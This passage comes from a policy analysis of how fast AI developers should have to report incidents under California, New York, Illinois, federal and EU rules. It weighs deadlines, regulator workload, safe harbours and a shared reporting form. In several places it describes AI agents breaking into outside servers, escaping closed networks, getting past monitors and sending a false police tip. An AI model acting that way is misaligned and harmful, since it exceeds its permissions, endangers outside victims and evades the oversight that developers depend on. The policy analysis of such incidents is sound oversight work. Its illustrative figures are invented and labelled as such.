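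Officials can therefore use weak early evidence to issue warnings that cause little disruption, and wait for better evidence before doing anything drastic. For this, they need the developer to state how confident it is. Developers would be reluctant to do so if the law treated every later correction as a violation, so the good-faith exceptions in the state laws are valuable.

### The incentive to recognise incidents late

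The best argument against a very short deadline is that it can make companies slower to admit that they have an incident. For example, a developer might need ten days to find out what an agent did, have lawyers who won't file anything before the investigation ends, and always use the whole reporting window.

| Window | When the company recognises the incident | When it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
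| 15 days | Day 0, because it has time to finish | Day 15 |
| 7 days | Day 10, after the investigation | Day 17 |
| 72 hours | Day 10, after the investigation | Day 13 |

Here the seven-day deadline produces a later report than the 15-day one. In general, a shorter window makes the report later if it delays recognition by more days than it saves. Moving from 15 days to seven saves eight days, so a company that takes nine days longer to recognise the incident reports one day later. Moving from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, so only a longer delay would cancel the benefit, but companies are also more tempted to delay.

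The AI laws are too new to show how often companies would do this. The risk is highest where the deadline runs from the company's own conclusion. Under the reasonable-belief triggers in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the company's legal opinion matters much less. If the logs show on day 2 that an agent has caused a reportable incident, the 72-hour report is due on day 5, even if the lawyers are still discussing how to classify it.

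Ortega's proposal would go further by settling some of these questions before release. Before publishing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a programmer with no hacking experience to find and exploit a security flaw. If such a programmer then did so with the model's help, the developer couldn't spend two weeks debating whether it mattered. But developers would have a reason to write vague claims, which few events could weaken, so someone would have to review the cases critically.

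Employees can make late recognition riskier for a company because they know when colleagues first raised the alarm. California protects staff who report dangers or violations, and according to Morrison Foerster, Illinois also has whistleblower protections. California also requires a large developer to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, but the developer has to share those concerns with its officers and directors only once a quarter. If the company argues that it "discovers" an incident only when its leaders hear of it, an engineer's warning on 2 January might not start the 15-day reporting period until the end of March.

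Legislators could fix this with a definition California already has. SB 53's whistleblower rules define "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law could treat a developer as knowing whatever these employees know. The developer would then have little to gain from keeping bad news from its leaders.

### When nobody knows whose agent it was

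Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and the public learned the answer five days later. If a 72-hour deadline had started with the victim's discovery, it would have run out before anyone knew who had to report. Under all six rules, however, a developer's deadline starts only when the developer has some knowledge of its own, so it can still meet a short deadline when attribution is slow. But in such cases the deadline can't help during the days when the victim most needs information.

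Victims could start the process themselves. The reporting systems in the three states and the FRONTIER Act accept reports from the public, though officials don't have to read them. If officials had to review reports from victims of suspected AI agents, they could ask every frontier developer to search its records for the victim's internet addresses. Contacting perhaps 15 developers would take the office a morning, although the searches would take longer. A developer that found a match would then have the facts that trigger its own reporting deadline.

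Attribution is harder when it is unclear whether a model caused a harm at all, as with a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Neither seven nor 15 days is long enough to settle that question. A short deadline can still work if the law requires only a reasonable suspicion, as the EU's Code does, and if developers can state their doubts in the report.

### What seven days offers over 72 hours and 15 days

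The value of a shorter window depends on how quickly the danger passes. Suppose a danger has the same chance, p, of ending each day, either because someone contains it or because the damage is complete. The probability that it still exists after n days is (1 − p)^n. The invented rates below illustrate this. The last column is the average wait for a quarterly summary.

| Danger | Chance of ending each day | After 24 hours | After 72 hours | After 7 days | After 15 days | After 45 days |
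| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent attacking a server | 50% | 50% | 13% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| An unrepaired flaw in a shared tool | 10% | 90% | 73% | 48% | 21% | 1% |
| Stolen weights that a criminal still holds | 1% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 64% |

For the agent attack, a seven-day deadline is nearly as useless as a 15-day one. The danger from the stolen weights will probably outlast all the short deadlines, so a few days make little difference once the theft is complete. The choice matters most for dangers that last a week or two, like the flaw in a shared tool. Moving from 15 days to seven raises the chance that a warning arrives in time from 21% to 48%, about half the improvement that a 72-hour deadline would bring.

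A seven-day deadline is also more practical than a 72-hour one because it always includes five weekdays, while 72 hours can fall mostly on a weekend. A small developer without lawyers available at weekends could still get legal advice and check its logs properly in that time.

Some investigations take longer than seven days. Anthropic's review of the false police tip took nine or ten, and that was a fairly simple incident. If legislators would accept only one deadline, seven days would be a reasonable compromise, though it would be too slow for an emergency and too short for a full explanation.

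### Stolen weights, dangerous capabilities and near misses

These three kinds of report need different deadlines because officials would use them differently.

Reporting stolen weights is most urgent while the thief is still copying them or might still be caught, so a 24-hour deadline is appropriate. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours and the Code's five days may both be too long to interrupt a theft, though a report within either limit would help officials prepare for what the thief might do next.

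A newly discovered capability usually isn't an emergency while the model stays inside the company under tight control, but the government needs to hear about it before more people can use the model. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A capability report could be due before that decision takes effect or within 15 days, whichever comes first. The Moran bill's seven-day deadline would often come sooner, but a company could still release the model before reporting.

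For near misses, a good explanation is usually more valuable than a fast one, so a developer might have 30 days to explain what almost happened and why it didn't. Speed matters more when a near miss exposed a weakness nobody has repaired, because another agent could exploit it tomorrow. The Code doesn't require separate reports on near misses, but a final report on a serious incident must include any patterns connected to it, such as data on near misses. The Code also lets signatories report similar incidents together if they occur within the reporting period, which would work well for near misses too. The Moran bill is less flexible because the Secretary can shorten its seven-day limit but can't extend it.

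Setting different deadlines for different types of incident creates arguments about which one applies, such as whether an attack on a water plant falls under the Code's two-day limit or its five-day one. The Code's order of urgency is also a little odd, because it allows more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, although the model that contributed to the death may still be giving other people the same advice.

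It would be simpler to base the deadline on whether the danger is continuing. A company usually knows this before it knows the correct legal category, and the shorter deadline could apply whenever it isn't sure. The Moran bill's wording, "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm", would suit this rule, but the bill doesn't set a number of hours. The states set a 24-hour limit, but only for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Combining the bill's wording with the states' 24 hours would cover both a thief who is copying weights and an agent still loose on the internet.

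### A short notice followed by a fuller account

Requiring two reports would remove most of the conflict between speed and accuracy. A developer would send a brief notice within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, or within 24 hours if the danger is continuing. The notice would state the model and version, when staff first noticed the problem, whether it is still happening, who outside the company may be affected, and whom to call. A fuller report would follow, perhaps within 30 days.

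Two incidents from 2026 show how this might work, assuming that the law covered them:

| | Notice due | What the company did | Full account due | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False police tip, discovered 28 September | 1 October | Told the police on 7 or 8 October | 28 October | Published a report on 9 October |
| Hugging Face break-in, linked to OpenAI on 20 July | 23 July | Announced its role on 21 July | 19 August | Published a technical report on 26 August |

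The notice would have helped more with the police tip than with the Hugging Face break-in. If the regulator had forwarded it promptly, the police could have heard roughly a week sooner, while Anthropic continued its technical review. The notice would have added little for the break-in, and OpenAI would have needed another week for the full account. A law could allow an extension if the company explained what it still had to investigate.

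The American texts either make the fuller account optional or set no deadline for it. The Code has a full sequence of reports, but the initial one must cover seven kinds of information, which is a lot to assemble in two days during an attack on a power grid.

The main risk of the two-part design is that developers will file many hurried notices that nobody follows up. The FDA's cancer office had this problem with its safety reports, most of which were uninformative. Near misses therefore shouldn't need an early notice unless the weakness is still open. Developers should also have to close every notice, either by giving a full account or by withdrawing the notice and explaining why it was a false alarm. The regulator could then see how often early reports were wrong, and whether one company withdrew far more than the others.

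A technical update on day seven could still be useful between the two documents. By then, a developer should often know which safeguard failed and how the agent got past it, even if it doesn't yet know why the model tried. That is enough for other developers to check for the same weakness, provided the regulator passes the update on.

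## The burden on developers and regulators

Writing a first report within seven days is a small burden for a large developer. The larger burden is maintaining the ability to notice an incident, find the records and tell someone who can act on it. Regulators' workload depends much more on how the law defines an incident than on the deadline. In the illustrative figures below, a rule covering every attempt to get round a safeguard produces 10,000 times as many reports as one that requires an injury. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours adds only about 30%.

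### What a developer needs in place

Developers need to monitor their internal tests and training runs as well as the products they sell. The Frontier Model Forum suggests pairing automated monitoring with manual review. This seems wise, since Anthropic's first automated search missed one of its four break-ins.

Developers have to keep logs for longer than it takes them to notice a problem. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days and a January break-in only in August. If it had deleted its records after 30 days, it would probably have found neither.

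An engineer who sees something odd needs one place to send it, and somebody there has to decide the same day whether a lawyer should look. At OpenAI, a team noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about them. Written criteria help, as long as they are questions an engineer can answer without legal training, such as whether an agent sent traffic out of a closed network, used a password nobody gave it, or reached another organisation's systems, and whether anyone is hurt. The lawyer can then work out which laws apply.

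A developer also needs someone who can sign a report without waiting for a board meeting, and a deputy for that person. The FRONTIER Act would make each large developer register a primary, secondary and tertiary contact with the Department of Commerce. A developer could authorize the same three people to sign reports.

A seven-day deadline helps a small company because it doesn't require a night shift. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, whereas one trained person and a deputy could meet a seven-day deadline by working only weekdays. However, a developer that must also meet New York's 72-hour deadline needs weekend cover anyway.

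### What companies have disclosed

There isn't much public evidence about which companies have procedures for reporting serious incidents. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information for any of the five. The companies may have had unpublished internal procedures. The search also predated SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

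Two companies gave details in the institute's survey. OpenAI reported written response plans, thresholds for escalating a problem, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model version worldwide, which it had used on an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that it could withdraw a model within 12 hours and had run a live drill in the past year. It also reported having a named incident commander, a round-the-clock roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

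These are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI's experience shows that an on-call roster guarantees little. In June 2026, its on-call staff advised letting the hacking test continue after an alert. The company seems to have lacked a rule for sending such alerts to someone who would consider whether they were reportable.

Developers have more experience reporting on other people's misconduct than on their own incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published reports on criminals and state-backed groups that misused their models, but they chose when to publish them. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection, and Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute quotes no deadline for either commitment.

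### One incident, six recipients

The following invented incident is reportable almost everywhere. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer discovers that an agent in an internal test has broken into the servers of a hospital group with sites in Chicago and Lyon. The developer stops the agent that day. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March, the hospital group tells the developer that the intrusion disrupted its drug-dispensing system and injured a patient in Chicago. Investigators confirm the connection on Monday 8 March.

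This example assumes that Congress has passed the Moran bill, that the Secretary of Commerce has left the reporting deadline at the full seven days, and that the model is on sale in Europe. It also assumes that nobody is still in danger, so the 24-hour duties don't apply.

| Recipient | What starts the clock | Clock starts | First report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious breach | 1 March | Saturday 6 March |
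| New York's Department of Financial Services | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that a loss of control injured someone | 3 March, 10 am | Saturday 6 March, 10 am |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois's Attorney General | Same | Same | Same |
| US Department of Commerce | Reasonable belief that the agent gained unauthorised access | 1 March | Monday 8 March |
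| California's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of the incident | 3 March, or 8 March if discovery means confirmation | 18 or 23 March |

The seven-day deadline puts little extra time pressure on this developer, because four of the six reports are due two days earlier. But it adds another legal test, which the incident meets before anyone knows about the injury.

If the developer resolves the incident on 12 April, the EU's Code also requires an update by 3 April and a final report by 11 June. Two supplemental reports to Commerce bring the total to ten documents. At 20 hours each and $300 an hour, they take 200 hours and cost $60,000, on top of an investigation the developer would have needed anyway. The cost is negligible for Google, but for a start-up with one lawyer this is five weeks of work.

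Keeping the ten documents consistent may be harder than writing them. The developer will know more on 18 March than it did on 6 March, so its report to California will differ from its report to Illinois. A prosecutor who compares the two might mistake an honest correction for concealment.

### How many reports a year

The number of reports a regulator receives depends mostly on the definition. All the figures below are illustrative. Suppose that:

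- ten developers each run 200 million agent sessions a year
- an agent tries to get round a safeguard once in every 100,000 sessions
- an agent breaks into an outside system once in every 100 million sessions, close to the four break-ins Anthropic found in 481 million transcripts
- one break-in in ten injures somebody
- companies file 10% more reports with a seven-day window than with a 15-day one, and 30% more with a 72-hour one, because they have less time to rule out false alarms

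| What is reportable | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-ins that injure someone | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All break-ins | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| Every attempt to get round a safeguard | 20,000 | 22,000 | 26,000 |

The first row resembles the state laws, and the second is closer to the FRONTIER Act. The third is roughly what category (A) of the Moran bill would produce if read literally. The assumed rate of attempts could easily be wrong, but even if it is ten times too high, the third row is still 1,000 times the first.

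Suppose an official needs three hours to review a report and has 1,500 hours a year to do it. One official can review 500 reports a year, so reviewing 22,000 a year would take 44 officials. An office with only five would fall behind immediately. If it read reports in the order they arrived, one that came in at the end of the first month would wait nearly eight months, even if the developer had met its seven-day deadline. A 15-day deadline would make almost no difference to when the report was read.

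Commerce could avoid most of this without changing the bill. Each developer could file one weekly report listing every minor attempt discovered since its last report, which would meet the seven-day limit and produce 520 reports a year. Developers would still report serious cases separately. The bill doesn't expressly allow combined reports, but the U.S. House of Representatives text directs the Secretary to minimise "undue reporting burden", which should be enough authority for such a rule. The weekly lists would be long, so officials would need software to pick out unusual entries.

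### Who would read them

None of the likely recipients seems ready for thousands of reports. California's emergency office handles its reports through a centre that also helps public bodies in the state defend their networks, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre's staff should understand break-ins but may have less experience with models that deceive their developers.

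The office has little legal power to act on the reports it reads. The California Governor's November recommendations would expand incident reporting, giving the office more reports to read. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown, so mistakes in reading the reports would matter more.

Under both federal bills, reports would go to the Commerce Department, whose AI testing centre was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $200,000 each, the 44 officials in the example would cost $8.8 million, or 88% of the centre's budget. The centre has lost staff, stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. One director lasted days this year, and the next resigned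 after a few months.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the President could bring it more money. Developers might also write less candid reports if they expected political advisers to read them.

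Neither bill names the centre as the recipient of reports or funds it. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. New York's arrangement is better because large developers pay for the office that receives their reports. The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments should build the capacity to respond while they introduce the duty to report. Its members would benefit from a slower start to reporting, but the arithmetic supports their argument.

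The EU's AI Office is better equipped, with broad enforcement powers and a staff that the Commission put at more than 125 in 2025, but most of them have other work, including AI policy and support for European developers. The office also has to assess reports in which a model's role is unclear, and each of those takes much longer than three hours.

### Keeping the reports safe

A collection of incident reports would be very useful to an attacker. It might describe which monitors agents had evaded at several companies, and which flaws nobody had yet repaired. A government might not be able to keep it secure. In January 2024 a hacker broke into a system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that held security plans for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hacker had taken any data, but couldn't rule out that they had seen some.

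Sending reports to more recipients also raises the risk of a breach. If each recipient has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one of the six in the hospital example has one is about 6%. If Commerce shared reports with the attorneys general of all 50 states, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, the chance would be about 40%. A single federal database would be less likely to have a breach, but a breach would expose everything in it.

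The FRONTIER Act's limits on which staff can see reports apply to every report. According to Counsel Stack, California's limits apply only to reports related to a developer's internal use of its models, so a report about a public product doesn't clearly get the same protection.

The best precaution is probably to keep the most dangerous details out of the database. In a first report, a developer can state that an agent escaped through a flaw in a network program without explaining how to exploit it. An official can then examine the details at the developer's offices. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers require their auditors to review material this way, with limits on taking notes and copies.

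### What an early report can cost a company

Suppose the developer in the hospital example writes on 6 March that a broken monitor probably let the agent out. By May it has established that the monitor worked. The patient's lawyers will quote the March report anyway. California's public-records exemption doesn't prevent a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. Prosecutors could use the report too.

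Publicly traded companies, such as Microsoft and Google's parent company, must also consider securities law. The SEC's four-day disclosure rule may not apply to the hospital break-in, because it covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or information. It is much more likely to apply to a theft of model weights. But the general ban on misleading investors applies in both cases. If a company told Commerce that its agents had repeatedly escaped, then told shareholders the next day that its controls were effective, the report to Commerce would be strong evidence that the statement to shareholders was misleading.

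A confidential report to a regulator doesn't by itself require the company to tell investors. But it may mean more people inside the company know something important that investors don't, so the company may have to stop them from trading its shares.

Suppose a company has had an incident that no outsider has noticed, and it would owe $50 million if someone proved it was at fault. The chance of that is 10% if the company stays silent and 60% if it files a candid report that others can use against it. These figures are again illustrative, and this simplified example leaves out reputation and conscience.

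| Choice | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Stay silent, with a $1 million fine if discovered | 10% × $51 million = $5.1 million |
| Report candidly, with no safe harbour | 60% × $50 million = $30 million |
| Report candidly, with a safe harbour that keeps the chance at 10% | 10% × $50 million = $5 million |

The $1 million fine barely affects the decision whether to report. Fines alone would make reporting cheaper than silence only if they exceeded $250 million, which would take more than 250 days of silence under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines. A safe harbour makes reporting cheaper immediately, but only by a small margin in this example, so it would work best combined with a substantial fine for hiding an incident.

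### Safe harbours and misconduct

Safe harbours could protect companies that deserve to be punished. A developer could ignore its monitors for months, file a report promptly when an agent escaped, and then argue that nobody could use the report against it. A victim could in theory still prove the case with other evidence, but when an incident happens entirely inside a company, the company holds all the evidence, and the victim might never learn what to ask for.

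American law has dealt with similar problems by protecting some documents without protecting the facts. Plaintiffs generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that a company was negligent, and they can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages. They can still examine the wreckage and question witnesses. In an AI incident, the logs are the closest equivalent to wreckage, so a company that deletes them should lose its protection.

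A reasonable safe harbour would therefore keep the report itself out of lawsuits, leave the logs and engineers' messages available to plaintiffs, and exclude companies that reported late, lied or acted recklessly. It would also let regulators act on what they learned, so the Moran bill goes too far in banning the use of reports to regulate the company. The FRONTIER Act gives developers too little protection. It would shield the independent verifiers of AI models from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone, but it gives no such protection to a developer that reports an incident.

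Warnings between developers also need some protection. Suppose one company tells another about a flaw in a monitoring tool they both use. The second company checks its logs and finds that an agent escaped through the same flaw, so it now has an incident to report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a reporting duty. A law could specify that the warning alone doesn't start the seven-day period, but the period should still start once the second company finds the incident in its own records. Otherwise a company could avoid its duty by arranging to hear about flaws from a competitor first.

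### Common forms, mutual recognition and small developers

A common form would be easy to design for the United States. California and the FRONTIER Act require much the same short list of facts, although Commerce could add to the Act's list by regulation. The EU requires more, but the extra questions could go on a second page.

A common form would still leave several definitions to check. Common definitions would solve this, but legislators can adopt the same bad definition, as New York did when it copied California's.

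Mutual recognition means that a report to one government satisfies another's law. As things stand, it would save the developer in the hospital example very little:

- California could accept the Moran bill's seven-day report, but it would have to withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule stopped meeting its standards.
- New York probably couldn't treat seven days as equivalent to 72 hours, unless the Secretary of Commerce shortened the federal deadline.
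- Illinois would refuse because the Moran bill doesn't require independent audits.
- The EU's AI Office would still need its own report.

The developer would therefore send five first reports instead of six. If the FRONTIER Act overrode the state laws, it would send two, one to Commerce and one to the AI Office, but the states would lose the power to ask for more. A shared portal would be less drastic. The developer would fill in one form by the earliest deadline, and the portal would send it to every authority whose law might apply. This would preserve the state laws, but the portal would need very good security.

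Exempting small developers from reporting would be a mistake, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's revenue. The FRONTIER Act treats a developer as large only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory valued at $32 billion according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, could spend far more than $1 billion and not count as large if it sold nothing. The bill sensibly spares smaller developers the audits and registration but requires them to report incidents.

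Small companies could get other help, such as 60 days instead of 30 to file the full account that follows a first notice. California encourages developers to voluntarily report incidents involving models below its computing threshold. Few companies are likely to volunteer a report that a court could later use against them, so a safe harbour might matter even more for these reports than for mandatory ones.
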